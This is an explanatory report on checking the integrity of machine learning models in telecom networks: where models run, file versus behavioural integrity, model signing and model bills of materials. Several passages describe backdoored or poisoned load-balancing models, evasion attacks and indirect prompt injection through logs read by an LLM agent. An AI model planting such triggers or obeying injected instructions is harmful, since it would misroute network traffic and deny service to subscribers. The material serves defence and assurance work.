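# Assuring the integrity of machine learning models in telecom networks

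## Where learned models work in a telecom network

Telecom operators use machine learning models to predict load, steer phones between cells, save energy and process radio signals. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data rather than on rules a developer wrote. Assuring its integrity means checking that it behaves as designed and that nobody has changed it without permission. How hard this is depends a good deal on where in the network the model runs and how many companies handle it.

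A phone, which the standards call user equipment, exchanges radio signals with a base station. The base stations together make up the radio access network (RAN), which *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) describes as the critical link between phones and the core network. The core network identifies subscribers, sets up their connections and passes their traffic to the internet. The operator uses a management system to configure equipment and collect measurements and alarms. Most of the rules for mobile networks come from 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations that publishes its specifications in numbered releases. Release 20 is now in preparation.

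Learned models work in the core, in the controllers of the radio network, and on the radio link itself.

### Analytics in the core

The core has a function devoted to analytics, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which 3GPP introduced with Release 16 in 2020. It gathers data from other core functions and from the management system, and returns statistics about the past or predictions, for example of the load on part of the core or where a phone will move next. 3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description* divides the NWDAF in two. The Model Training logical function (MTLF) trains models. The Analytics logical function (AnLF) runs them on new data, a step called inference, and delivers the results. An NWDAF may contain one or both of these functions, and an operator may arrange many NWDAFs in a tree. The NWDAF only supplies analytics, and the functions that receive them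 determine how to use them.

The AnLF and MTLF can run on different machines, possibly from different vendors, so the MTLF needs a way to send the model to the AnLF. 3GPP's *Procedure for ML Model Provisioning* describes the exchange. The AnLF sends a request that identifies the kind of analytics it needs a model for, and may specify an area, a time period or a desired accuracy. The MTLF checks whether an existing model is suitable and, if none is, can collect new data and train further. It then replies with a file address, from which the AnLF fetches the model. The reply may limit the model to a stated area and period, and if the MTLF later retrains the model, it notifies the AnLF of the new version. Vendors agree on the file format between themselves, and an MTLF can register a list of the vendors that may retrieve its models.

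The Release 18 text left the storage of pre-trained models outside 3GPP's scope. 3GPP's later *ADRF* assigns storage to the Analytics Data Repository Function (ADRF), which keeps collected data, analytics and the model files that MTLFs have trained. Other functions can store, retrieve and delete models there, according to 3GPP's *ADRF Services*. A model may therefore sit in a shared store between training and use, where anyone with write access can change what several AnLFs later run.

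### Control of the radio network

A traditional base station ties the operator to one manufacturer. The radio unit near the antenna, the processing unit behind it and the protocol between them are all proprietary, as Kirana and colleagues explain. O-RAN, an architecture from an industry body called the O-RAN Alliance, splits the base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit, and connects them through open interfaces so that different vendors can supply them.

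O-RAN also has a dedicated platform for control decisions, the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), on which an operator can install third-party applications. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two RICs by their time limits. The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. An xApp receives measurements from the base-station units and sends commands back, for instance to move phones to a less crowded cell. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, whose control loops take longer than 1 second. It is part of Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), the system that installs, configures and retires applications. Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would act faster than xApps, in under 10 milliseconds, and run on or beside the distributed and central units.

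Guidance flows downward through this arrangement. An rApp draws on measurements and history from the whole network and sends policies to the near-real-time RIC, where xApps apply them. Because the SMO has the widest view, engineers usually train models there as well, Mayhoub and colleagues note, and then deploy them to whichever RIC or base-station unit needs them. (Some xApps and rApps contain no learned model at all and follow hand-written rules.)

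### Models on the air interface

A base station with many antennas needs a current estimate of how the path through the air (the channel) distorts its signal. The phone measures this distortion and reports it as channel state information (CSI). *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025) gives a typical interval between reports of 40 to 160 ms, long enough for a fast-moving phone's channel to change substantially. More frequent reports would fix this but use more uplink capacity. A prediction model instead uses earlier measurements to estimate the channel 4 or 8 ms ahead. 3GPP's *AI/ML-based CSI prediction* specifies that in Release 19 the model must be in the phone.

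In beam management, too, a model reduces the measurement needed. The base station sends its signal in narrow beams, and measuring every candidate beam takes airtime, so the model predicts the best beams from a few measurements or from past ones. In positioning, a model either locates a phone by matching its signal pattern against known patterns or supplies an intermediate estimate to a conventional method. Release 19 added CSI prediction, beam prediction and model-based positioning to the binding standard, as *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) sets out.

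CSI compression has taken longer. An encoder in the phone compresses the channel report and a decoder in the base station reconstructs it, so two companies may each own half of one model. According to *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025), 3GPP used Release 19 to further study the trade-off between performance and complexity, comparing learned compression with the conventional codebook in results from ten sources. Release 20 is meant to specify learned compression. Huang and colleagues list three ways for two makers to match their halves: share a reference model, exchange the encoder's parameters, or align the training datasets. *Will 6G be the first generation with an AI air interface* (Sundberg, 2025), a set of Ericsson slides from October 2025, lists major components as still under discussion, with completion due by the end of December 2026. Splitting the model makes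 its integrity harder to assure, because a base-station vendor's decoder can be identical to the approved file and still produce bad channel estimates after a phone maker updates the encoder.

### One model from data to retirement

A learned model can decide which cells to put into sleep mode when traffic is low. 3GPP's specification for managing models, TS 28.105 (ETSI, 2025), allows an operator to train such a model in the management system and run it in the base station.

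The data are performance measurements, traces from phones, alarms and configuration changes from the operator's own network. The operator can offer data for training, but the training function may select all, some or none of them, and may add others.

Training then sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each input and intermediate result counts toward the output. Sarikaya and Schott (2025), in *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G*, describe a loop that runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights until the error falls below a threshold. The training function also validates the model on separate data and trains it again if its performance differs too much from that on the training data. The algorithm behind the weights usually belongs to the equipment vendor, and 3GPP treats it as proprietary and out of scope.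 An operator can therefore supply the data, host the training and hold the finished model file without having access to the algorithm's design.

Federated learning is the usual way to train a model when privacy or data volume prevents the data from leaving the place where they were collected. A server sends the current model to several parties, which can be phones, base stations or NWDAFs. Each party trains the model on its own data and returns only its changes to the weights. The server combines these changes, commonly by averaging them, and sends out the updated model for another round. The server never receives the raw data, which protects privacy but also prevents the server from inspecting them.

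A model is tested before deployment on data that was not used to train or validate it. The operator can then run the model in a copy of the network environment, a step called emulation, to check whether it harms other functions. Al-Kanani and Yao (2025), in *AI/ML Management*, present emulation as a way to reduce risk before deployment, but it is optional in the specification.

Somebody then packages the weights with metadata, such as a version number and the conditions the training data covered, and transfers the package. Three ordinary security tools matter here. A *hash* is a short fixed-length digest computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, so two parties can compare digests to check whether they hold the same model. A hash alone does not identify who made the file, so the maker adds a *digital signature*, computed from the hash with a private key that only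 the maker holds. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. An *access token* is a digital pass, valid for a limited time, that a program presents to show that it may use a particular service, such as downloading a model.

The base station loads the model and begins inference. Under TS 28.105, the operator can still switch off the model or the whole inference function, restrict the range of the outputs, and set the performance threshold below which the training function may retrain. Retraining is routine because traffic patterns shift away from the training data (drift). A retrained version takes the same kinds of input and gives the same kinds of output, but its weights are different, so it is a new file with a new hash. If a network retrains every week, somebody has to approve a new file each time.

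Monitoring gets harder when the model runs in a phone. For CSI prediction, Huang and colleagues describe a score called squared generalised cosine similarity, which compares the predicted antenna setting p with the true one t:

SGCS = |pᴴt|² / (‖p‖² ‖t‖²)

Here pᴴ is the conjugate transpose of p. The score is 1 when the two settings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the reporting mode that sends the least data, the phone computes the score itself and sets a single warning bit after several consecutive readings below a threshold. The phone can instead send the score, or send both the predicted and the measured channel so that the base station can compute it. Sending both channels uses the most airtime, and Huang and colleagues expect this mode to be used mainly for debugging.

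The 3GPP life cycle ends at inference and has no separate step for retiring a model. In practice the operator deactivates the model and deletes the stored copy, though it has reason to keep the previous version in case the new one performs poorly.

The sleeping-cell model involves fairly few organizations. The operator supplies the data, a vendor supplies the algorithm, and an integrator may assemble equipment from several suppliers. Other models involve more organizations. Aira Technologies (2026) describes an rApp that it produced with generative AI, intended for AT&T's network and hosted on Ericsson's platform. TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test* covers a version in which the application runs in Amazon's cloud and connects to the operator's RIC from there. For CSI prediction, the vendor trains the model and the subscriber's phone runs it, so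 the operator may never hold the file. Al-Kanani and Yao list, among 3GPP's plans for Release 20, a study of how the operator's management system could deliver models to phones.

### What operators run and what they are still trying out

Core analytics has the oldest standard of the three. The standard shows that operators can buy the function to a common specification, but not how many of them run it.

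In radio control, the slow loops are ahead of the fast ones. TelecomTV lists AT&T, Vodafone, Telstra and Swisscom among the early adopters of Ericsson's SMO product. But an operator can adopt an SMO without letting learned rApps change its live network, and in the same article James Crawshaw of the research firm Omdia said that only a small number of suppliers had demonstrated successful production-level deployments through O-RAN interfaces. He was praising an Ericsson launch, so his view of its rivals deserves some caution, but even that product was still being tested at Vivo Brazil. Aira Technologies' rApp ran in 2025 in a test environment built to resemble AT&T's network, and the 2026 follow-up was a trade-show demonstration.

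Learned models inside radio processing are further from commercial use. In September 2026, *AI-RAN leaves the lab; 5G apps don’t, yet* (Blackman, 2026) reported live-network trials, with commercial breakthroughs some way off. (AI-RAN covers both AI that improves the radio network and radio equipment that carries other AI workloads.) A month later, Nokia (2026) reported that Elisa had run voice, mobile data and video analytics together on one platform in its Helsinki 5G network, that BT was preparing a live trial in Birmingham for 2027, and that Deutsche Telekom had measured typical uplink gains of 10–15% from learned channel estimation in the laboratory. This is a vendor's account of its own product. The Elisa result mostly concerns sharing hardware between radio and other work, not whether a learned model can be trusted with the signal.

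Operators have also begun to deploy AI agents, which are programs that interpret instructions and call other software. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions. The longer-term aim is for agents to carry out decisions without human involvement.

### How far a wrong model reaches

According to 3GPP's *AI/ML management*, deployed models can directly affect how the network behaves, for better or worse. If the sleeping-cell model underestimates evening traffic near a stadium, it switches cells off as the crowd arrives, and the phones move to neighbouring cells and overload them. The fault is local if only one base station runs the model, but if the operator has loaded the same file into a thousand, the error can appear wherever similar conditions arise, possibly on the same evening. A faulty rApp can also spread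 errors, because its policies shape the decisions of xApps that are not themselves faulty.

Some models act too fast for staff to check each decision for mistakes. An xApp that acts every 100 ms makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and one that acts at the 10 ms limit makes 360,000. Staff can review only the policy, the alarms and the totals. Even a slower model's output may be used without human review. Core functions act automatically on NWDAF predictions, for example, and by the time dropped calls show up in the statistics, several steps may separate them from the prediction that caused them. The operator can switch the model off or narrow its outputs, but only after someone has noticed that the model is the cause.

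## What integrity means for a learned model

Security engineers usually take a model's integrity to mean that nobody has altered its file without permission, while machine learning researchers may take it to mean that the model gives the outputs it should. An operator needs both properties, and the checks for one reveal little about the other.

*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) describes a traffic-steering xApp of the kind an operator might buy from an outside vendor. It uses an LSTM, a neural network suited to sequences, to predict traffic load from recent measurements. If the model predicts congestion, the xApp can order the base station to hand a phone over to a less crowded cell. O-RAN's interfaces also let the xApp read each phone's signal strength, throughput and delay, and change which neighbouring cells may receive handovers. Someone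 who corrupts the model can make it forecast congestion in nearly empty cells, so that the xApp moves phones into full ones. Katsis and colleagues warn that the overload could then cascade and deny service.

### Two kinds of integrity

Say the contract requires the model to forecast each cell's load ten seconds ahead, to within 10 percentage points, at least 95% of the time. (These figures are only for illustration.)

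*File integrity* means that the stored model is bit for bit the one the operator approved. The operator checks it by comparing hashes:

H(stored file) = H(approved file)

*Behavioural integrity* means that the model's outputs meet its design requirement on the inputs it meets in the network. For the xApp's model:

P(|f(x) − y| ≤ 10) ≥ 0.95

Here f(x) is the forecast from measurements x, y is the cell's actual load, and P is the share of forecasts in live operation. A matching hash is no evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because the comparison uses neither inputs nor forecasts. The behavioural condition doesn't check the file, so a completely different model could satisfy it.

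The established idea of file integrity also applies to learned models. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the property that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost in an unauthorised or accidental way. Shirey distinguishes this from source integrity, which is about whether the source deserves trust, and correctness integrity, which is about whether the information is accurate and consistent. He notes that "correctness integrity" has no precise, well-known definition.

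Behavioural integrity has a precedent in satellite navigation. The *integrity* page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary collects about two dozen definitions, most of them about improper alteration. In navigation, however, integrity measures how far users can trust the information to be correct, and it includes timely warnings when they should not use it. The machine learning literature also tends to define integrity by behaviour. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) treats integrity attacks as attacks on a model's outputs, and *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines integrity as the ability to function according to specified norms, understandably and predictably. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) combines both senses by making a tamper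 check on the packaged model one part of a broader property about behaviour.

Berto (2025), in *ML Assurance in 6G-Enabled Edge-Cloud Continuum Workflows*, argues that the conventional security definitions do not carry over unchanged to learned models. This seems only partly right, because the definition of file integrity does carry over. But knowing that a file is the right one is less useful for a learned model than for ordinary code. An engineer can often analyse ordinary code to see whether it is correct, whereas the weights of a learned model are opaque, as Katsis and colleagues point out.

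Four other properties are easy to confuse with these two:

- *Authenticity* means that the model came from the party named as its source. A vendor can be the authentic source of a terrible model.
- *Authorisation* means that a party has permission to do something. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls it a static property of the actor, while correctness depends on the situation. A compromised application with valid permissions can keep issuing permitted commands indefinitely.
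- *Accuracy* is a score on some chosen set of inputs. A model that is off by 8 points every time is not very accurate, but it meets the xApp's contract. A model with an excellent score on last year's traffic may fail the contract tonight.
- *Robustness* is the ability to withstand attacks. A fragile model can have behavioural integrity for years if nobody attacks it.

### Integrity violations in the NIST and ETSI sense

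NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a predictive model to misperform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions an attacker wants. The attacker can do this by *poisoning*, which corrupts the training data or training updates, or by *evasion*, which manipulates the inputs to a finished model. *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), technical report TR 104 051 from the European standards body ETSI, shortens the definition to an erosion of model integrity that elicits incorrect results through evasion or poisoning. This version is circular because it defines a violation of integrity as an erosion of integrity, so NIST's definition is better to work from.

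Both versions concern wrong results, whereas integrity in ordinary security concerns altered bits. In an evasion attack on the xApp, the attacker manipulates measurements without changing the model. Every hash still matches, but NIST counts the attack as an integrity violation. Conversely, an intruder might flip the least significant bit of one weight without noticeably changing any forecast. This breaks file integrity but falls outside NIST's definition because it does not make the model misperform.

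NIST's term is also narrower than behavioural integrity, because it requires an attacker. The taxonomy excludes design flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without one. If a new housing estate changes the evening traffic and the forecasts go wrong, this is not an integrity violation in NIST's sense, but the xApp still sends phones into full cells. An operator who sees bad forecasts usually does not know yet whether an attacker caused them, so a definition that covers both cases is useful.

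### The argument for relying on a model

The operator wants to conclude that the xApp's model behaves as designed. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. The stated party made the model, from the stated data.
2. Those data were sound.
3. Tests show that the model meets its requirement.
4. Only authorised parties have changed it since.
5. The running copy is the approved one.
6. Conditions still match those tested, and the inputs are truthful.

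Therefore the model behaves as designed.

Even if all six premises hold, the conclusion is only probable, because tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. "As designed" also means only that the model meets its stated requirement. If that requirement omits emergency calls, a model can meet it and still handle them badly.

The evidence for premise 1 is provenance, a checkable record of who made the model, from which data and by which process. The vendor's signature on the weights supplies only part of this record, because it identifies the signer but not the training data. The evidence for premise 2 comes from examining the data, or at least a description of where they came from. Katsis and colleagues suggest that operators require vendors to supply such descriptions, along with benchmark datasets. Provenance does not establish that the data were sound, since a flawless record can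 document the use of poisoned measurements. Inspecting a clean dataset does not help either if the vendor trained the xApp on a different one.

An operator that has tested a model itself still needs premises 1 and 2, because testers cannot try every input. A model that reads just ten measurements, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ possible inputs. Testers try a tiny sample, and an attacker can choose inputs they are unlikely to try. In discussing models that generate code for network design, ETSI warns that attackers can build poisoned models that appear to pass safety tests. Provenance and sound data give some reason for confidence in how the model behaves on untested inputs.

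But they cannot replace testing, because an honest vendor with clean data can still produce a poor model, or one that fits a different city's traffic. The evidence for premise 3 is the model's performance on data it has not seen, measured against the requirement. ETSI notes that operators may need a separate test bed because telecom systems are critical infrastructure.

Premises 4 and 5 need different evidence. For premise 4, the operator needs access controls and records that show who could write to the model store, who did, and who approved each version. For premise 5, it needs *attestation*, in which a running system provides evidence that it is executing the approved model and another party checks that evidence. The checker compares a hash measured on the running system with a *reference value*, the known-good hash.

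If an intruder replaces both the xApp's model and its reference value, attestation succeeds on a file the operator never approved, and only the access records can expose the swap. If the controller instead restarts after a crash and loads last month's version, the wrong model runs even though nobody has touched the store and the access records show no tampering.

Even very strong evidence about the running copy does not strengthen the rest of the argument. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine learning governance, distinguishes verifying that the advertised model made a prediction from having confidence in that prediction. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that outside software cannot tamper with. According to *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022), running training or inference in one prevents unauthorised direct changes to the model or its results,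 but does not control data preparation or the inputs. So this hardware can support premise 5, but not premise 2 or premise 6.

Premise 6 can become false even if nobody changes the model. The operator needs continuing evidence that live measurements resemble the test data and that forecasts match the loads that follow. It also needs reasons to trust the measurements, and Katsis and colleagues recommend cross-checking reports from several radio units. Authentication is not enough because, as Al-Eryani notes, an attacker can create a real radio condition and let a phone report it accurately.

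Even good monitoring cannot replace the earlier checks, although the operator ultimately cares about live behaviour. Monitoring usually detects a bad forecast after the xApp has acted on it, and it cannot detect a hidden fault that has not yet appeared.

### Hard cases

A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. ETSI describes a load-balancing model that an attacker has poisoned so that a specific trigger makes it overload specific cells. If the xApp's model has such a backdoor and the vendor has correctly signed the model file, the file is still intact and authentic, and it passes attestation.

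Which premise fails depends on how the backdoor got there. If somebody fed false measurements into the training data, premise 2 fails. If an intruder at the vendor altered the weights before signing, premise 1 fails, because the model no longer comes from the stated process and data. Katsis and colleagues cite a precedent in ordinary software, the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers inserted malicious code before the build and signing steps. They conclude that a signature is no evidence of the software's integrity, whereas Shirey defines a digital signature as a means of verifying both origin and integrity. These claims are compatible because a signature exposes changes made after signing, and the SolarWinds attackers made theirs before it.

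The backdoor also exposes a weakness in the example contract. The 5% allowance comes to 72 minutes a day, so a backdoor that ruins a cell's forecasts for an hour every evening could leave the model within its requirement. By the definition above, the model would still have behavioural integrity. A better requirement would fix this, perhaps one that applies the 95% limit to each hour separately and caps the worst error.

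Suppose the vendor retrains the xApp's model on last month's traffic with the operator's permission. Every weight changes, and so does the hash, but this is not a breach of data integrity in Shirey's sense because the change was neither unauthorised nor accidental. Premise 4 holds, and the other premises may still be true, but the operator no longer has evidence for them. Permission to retrain does not amount to approval of the new model, which needs its own provenance record, a check of the new data, new tests and a new reference value. If the operator updates the reference value but skips the tests, attestation will succeed even though the test results supporting premise 3 come from the old model.

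Compression is the clearest example of how a model can lose one kind of integrity and keep the other. Engineers can cut the weights to a quarter of their size by storing each one in 8 bits instead of 32. This changes the bits but may leave the forecasts almost the same. If the controller's software compresses the model automatically after approval, the running copy no longer matches the reference value, so premise 5 fails even though the model may still behave acceptably.

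The operator should still take the mismatch seriously. If the xApp moves phones when predicted load reaches 80%, a shift from 79.9% to 80.1% changes the decision. A small average difference does not show that such cases are rare, so premise 3 is also weaker. The simple solution is to compress the model first, then test and approve the compressed file.

The argument is harder to apply to a model that keeps learning in service. ETSI distinguishes offline models, which have separate training and deployment phases, from online models, which undergo continuous evaluation inside and outside the test environment. If the xApp adjusted its weights after every forecast, the reference value would be out of date within seconds. Premise 5 would then fail even when the model was working as designed, and the test results for premise 3 would apply to an earlier version of the model.

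Premise 4 also becomes unclear. Only the authorised learning program changes the weights, but it does so in response to measurements from phones, so anyone who can influence those measurements can influence the model without write access to anything. The operator could approve the learning program, the starting weights and a limit on how far the weights may move, and record every update. This would establish how the model changed, but not that it still works. The operator could instead freeze the model at intervals and test each frozen version before use. The argument would then hold again, but the model would adapt more slowly.

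The argument is hardest to apply to an agent built on a large language model. ETSI gives the example of an agent that triggers a workflow to redistribute traffic when it predicts congestion. Suppose the operator uses such an agent to choose policies for the xApp. The agent's behaviour depends on its weights, its prompt (the standing instructions), the tools it can call and the documents it retrieves. An employee who edits one sentence of the prompt without permission could redirect traffic across a city without changing the hash of the weights. That breaks premise 4 if the operator has counted the prompt as part of the model. The operator should do so, and should also approve and attest the tool list, the permissions and any fixed collection of documents.

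Live logs differ because nobody can approve a log before it exists. ETSI warns of *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places malicious instructions in logs that a language model will process, and other systems then execute those instructions. NIST lists both direct and indirect prompt injection among integrity violations for generative AI. This breaks premise 6 of the six-premise argument, but "truthful" does not quite describe what the inputs must be, because an instruction to move all traffic to one cell is neither true nor false. For an agent, premise 6 must also mean that text in the inputs cannot act as a command unless its author has the right to give one.

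If an outside company hosts the language model, the operator may be unable to hash the weights. *SoK* raises the possibility that a provider serves a simpler, cheaper model than the one it advertises. The operator would then need evidence from the provider for premise 5, as well as its own checks on the prompt, tools and documents.

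## Establishing where a model came from

Premise 1 is that the stated party made the model from the stated data. An operator can check the party by verifying a signature, but has to rely mostly on the vendor's claim about the data. Current tools can at best record that claim, sign it and tie it to one exact file.

### Signing a model

A learned model usually arrives as several files. The traffic-steering xApp's model might consist of a file of weights, a file of scaling factors for the raw measurements, and a configuration file that describes the layers. A change to any of them can change the forecast. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that maintains security tools for open-source software, publishes a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which treats such a set of files as one unit. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing leaves the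 model itself unchanged. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The vendor computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes a manifest, a list in which each entry gives a file's path and its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. It signs the manifest. According to OpenSSF, this one signature covers the whole list.
4. It records the signature in a public log.
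5. Before loading the model, the operator verifies the signature, checks who signed, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest.

Signing the manifest protects against an attacker mixing files from different versions of the model. If each file were only signed separately, an attacker could combine the weights from version 7 with the scaling factors from version 6. Both files would carry valid signatures, but the forecasts would be wrong.

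The log in step 4 belongs to Sigstore, an open-source signing system whose file format OMS uses. According to *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), Sigstore ties each signature to an identity the signer has proved by logging in, and logs both. New entries can be added to this kind of transparency log, but altering old ones leaves evidence. The log cannot stop a thief from signing in the vendor's name, but a vendor that watches it will notice a signature it did not make. OMS also works with a company's own certificates or a plain pair of keys, as OpenSSF notes. A vendor may prefer these if it doesn't want to announce its models publicly, but a stolen key can then go unnoticed for longer.

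### One changed weight

Suppose somebody changes a single weight in the xApp's model from 0.4120 to 0.4121 after the vendor has signed. The operator recomputes the hashes and gets this (the values are invented and shortened):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash the operator computes |
|---|---|---|
| weights.bin | 7c1e…a940 | 03f8…6d2b |
| scaling.json | b25d…11f7 | b25d…11f7 |
| config.json | 4e90…c83a | 4e90…c83a |

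The mismatch in the top row is enough to reject the model, but it does not show which weight changed or by how much, because even a tiny edit produces a completely different hash.

The attacker could also edit the manifest so that it lists 03f8…6d2b. The hashes would then match, but the vendor's signature would not verify on the edited manifest. If the attacker signed the edited manifest with a different key, the signature would be valid but from the wrong party. An operator that checks only that the model has a signature would accept it. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes as inputs the expected signer's identity and the service that vouches for that identity.

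If an attacker steals the vendor's signing credentials, or changes the model's weights before the vendor signs them, the model still passes every check. An old version also passes, because its signature remains valid. To prevent someone from reinstalling one, the operator needs its own list of the versions it currently accepts.

The main adopters of OMS so far are general model catalogues. NVIDIA signs each model version with it. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing tool, lists NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle as adopters. An operator that buys an rApp under contract can't assume that its supplier uses OMS, and would have to ask for it by name.

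The specification's scope is growing. A talk at the scientific computing conference SciPy (2025) extended the manifest to datasets and other associated files. By July 2026, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) described OMS as a chain of custody for models, datasets and agent workflows. This would suit an agent that chooses policies for the xApp, because one manifest could list the agent's prompt, tool descriptions and weights.

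### Records of what went into the model

In the same OpenSSF podcast, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's working group on AI, explains that inspecting a model's weights cannot reveal malware, because the harmful behaviour appears only when the model runs. So an operator that knows who signed the xApp's model still wants to know what the signer put into it.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions. If someone discovers a flaw in a library, the operator can search its SBOMs for every affected program. A bill of materials for a model also lists the datasets, any pre-trained model the developer started from, the model's architecture and its measured accuracy. If a supplier admits that one month of its traffic data was corrupt, the operator can look up which models were trained on it.

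CycloneDX, a bill-of-materials standard from the security non-profit OWASP, covers models as well as software. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to declare a model and attach a model card, a short description of the model's purpose and performance. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes a structured way to record how the parts of an AI system depend on one another. Without this record, a list might name two datasets and two models but not show which model was trained on which dataset.

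A bill of materials lists a model's components. To record how the model was made, each party can sign a statement about what it did. The in-toto framework provides a format for these statements, and SLSA, a set of supply-chain specifications, uses them to show that each step followed the rules. For the xApp, the training team might sign a statement that gives the hashes of the dataset, the training program and the resulting weights. The testing team could then sign another about the same weights. Atlas, a framework that Gan and Ghodsi discuss, collects such evidence inside a trusted execution environment to make it harder to forge.

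A dataset needs a hash of its own, because a web address can stay the same while the data behind it change. Gan and Ghodsi cite an attack in which an adversary buys the expired domain name that a published dataset points to and then serves whatever data they like. For data from many sources, their system uses a lattice hash, which hashes each record separately and adds the results:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

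Here h is an ordinary hash function whose output the system treats as a row of numbers, and q is the value at which each number wraps round to zero. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, the training program can shuffle records from a hundred base stations and still check each station's total against that station's signature. If it removes records, it can subtract their hashes from the total instead of starting again.

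A signed record of a model's origin can still be false. Gan and Ghodsi note that there is no certain way to verify that the information in model cards is true. A vendor can sign a bill of materials that leaves out an embarrassing dataset, and the signature will still verify. The signature does give the operator a specific claim that the vendor cannot later disown, which is useful in a contract dispute but of little use when the model's forecasts go wrong. An operator with access to the data can also recompute the dataset's hash, which confirms that it has the dataset named in the record but not that the vendor trained the model on it.

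### The Model BoM service in ETSI TS 104 033

ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) assigns part of this record-keeping to the computer that trains the model. It applies to platforms in data centres and at the network edge, in any industry. One service it describes produces proofs for a model bill of materials (Model BoM).

During training, the application sends information about the model to the platform's Model BoM module. That module passes the information to an integrity module, which computes a hash or signature and returns it. The Model BoM module builds a *proof manifest* from the result and sends it to the application. In ETSI's example, the information covers the pre-trained model, the training data, the training server, the test metrics, the test data and the organisation that ran the tests. An investigator can later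 use the proofs to confirm that nobody has edited the record.

The platform provides and protects the signing key. If a neutral company runs the platform, the model's developer cannot quietly rewrite the history of a failed model, but a vendor that runs its own platform is effectively vouching for itself. In either case, the platform signs whatever information the application sends, so if the application names the wrong dataset, the signed record will contain that error.

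ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the platform offer a Model BoM service and be able to verify a model's integrity before inference. Its specification uses "should" for both, which marks a recommendation, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. Secure boot, which checks the system's own software at startup, is required. A platform could therefore conform to the specification and still load model weights without verifying them. The specification also leaves the format of the proof manifest open, and ETSI acknowledges that the format needs more research and standardisation before Model BoMs can be widely used. Until then, an operator may receive different kinds of proof from different vendors.

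ETSI warns that a detailed bill of materials can help attackers plan an attack on a particular model with less effort. If the record for the sleeping-cell model names an open-source base model, an attacker can download that base model and practise on it. ETSI suggests dividing the entries into public ones and private ones with strict access control, and choosing entries for suitability rather than completeness. For a telecom operator, it probably makes sense to set this division by contract, with the operator receiving the full record and everyone else very little.

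### Deliveries to an O-RAN network

In an O-RAN network, the vendor signs the application package for an xApp or rApp, and the SMO validates the package before installing it. Each delivery includes a software bill of materials. If the package contains the model's weights, the signature covers them as well as the code.

The package signature cannot cover weights that the application downloads after installation, because they were not in the package when the vendor signed it. Downloading weights later is common because it lets a vendor update a model without reissuing the application. In core analytics, for example, the AnLF fetches each model from an address that the MTLF sends. An operator should therefore ask the vendor which files the application downloads after installation and who signs them.

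The vendor can extend the protection to later downloads by including a hash or a public key in the signed package for the application to check them with. If the package contains the hash of the permitted weights, the application will accept only that exact file, and every retrained model will need a new package. If it contains a public key instead, the application will accept any weights the vendor signs. This is far more convenient, but new weights can then reach the RIC without passing through the operator's approval process. An operator that wants the final say could require its own signature as well, and add it only after testing.

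A software bill of materials (SBOM) may show that the package contains a file called weights.bin, but ETSI notes that current SBOM formats do not cover information such as training data and pre-trained models. The vendor can therefore deliver everything O-RAN asks for without giving the operator any description of the training data.

Katsis and colleagues count the procurement and onboarding of outside xApps, rApps and models among the gaps in current O-RAN guidance. An operator can require and validate every signature and still have no method for vetting the training data or the internal logic of the weights. Most of the earlier surveys that Katsis and colleagues compare with their own leave out secure procurement of AI models entirely. They fault one of these surveys for concentrating on the software delivery pipeline and omitting reproducible builds, benchmark datasets, training metadata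 and watermarks.

A standards body such as O-RAN can write a clear test for a signature, which either verifies or doesn't, but it would struggle to write one for a neural network's internal logic because there is no accepted method for reading that logic from the weights. Reproducible builds are also harder for models than for software, since training involves random choices and the results can depend on the hardware. These difficulties do not justify omitting training metadata. O-RAN could require a model bill of materials with each delivery, as it already does for software, although the operator would have to take some of the entries on trust.

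### Fine-tuned and jointly made models

If the operator buys the xApp's model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on traffic from its own cells, the vendor's signature no longer matches the file. The vendor has no reason to sign a new version it did not make. The operator can sign it, but has no first-hand knowledge of how the vendor trained the original.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that compression and pruning cause the same difficulty, and that most signing systems assume a single trusted signer.

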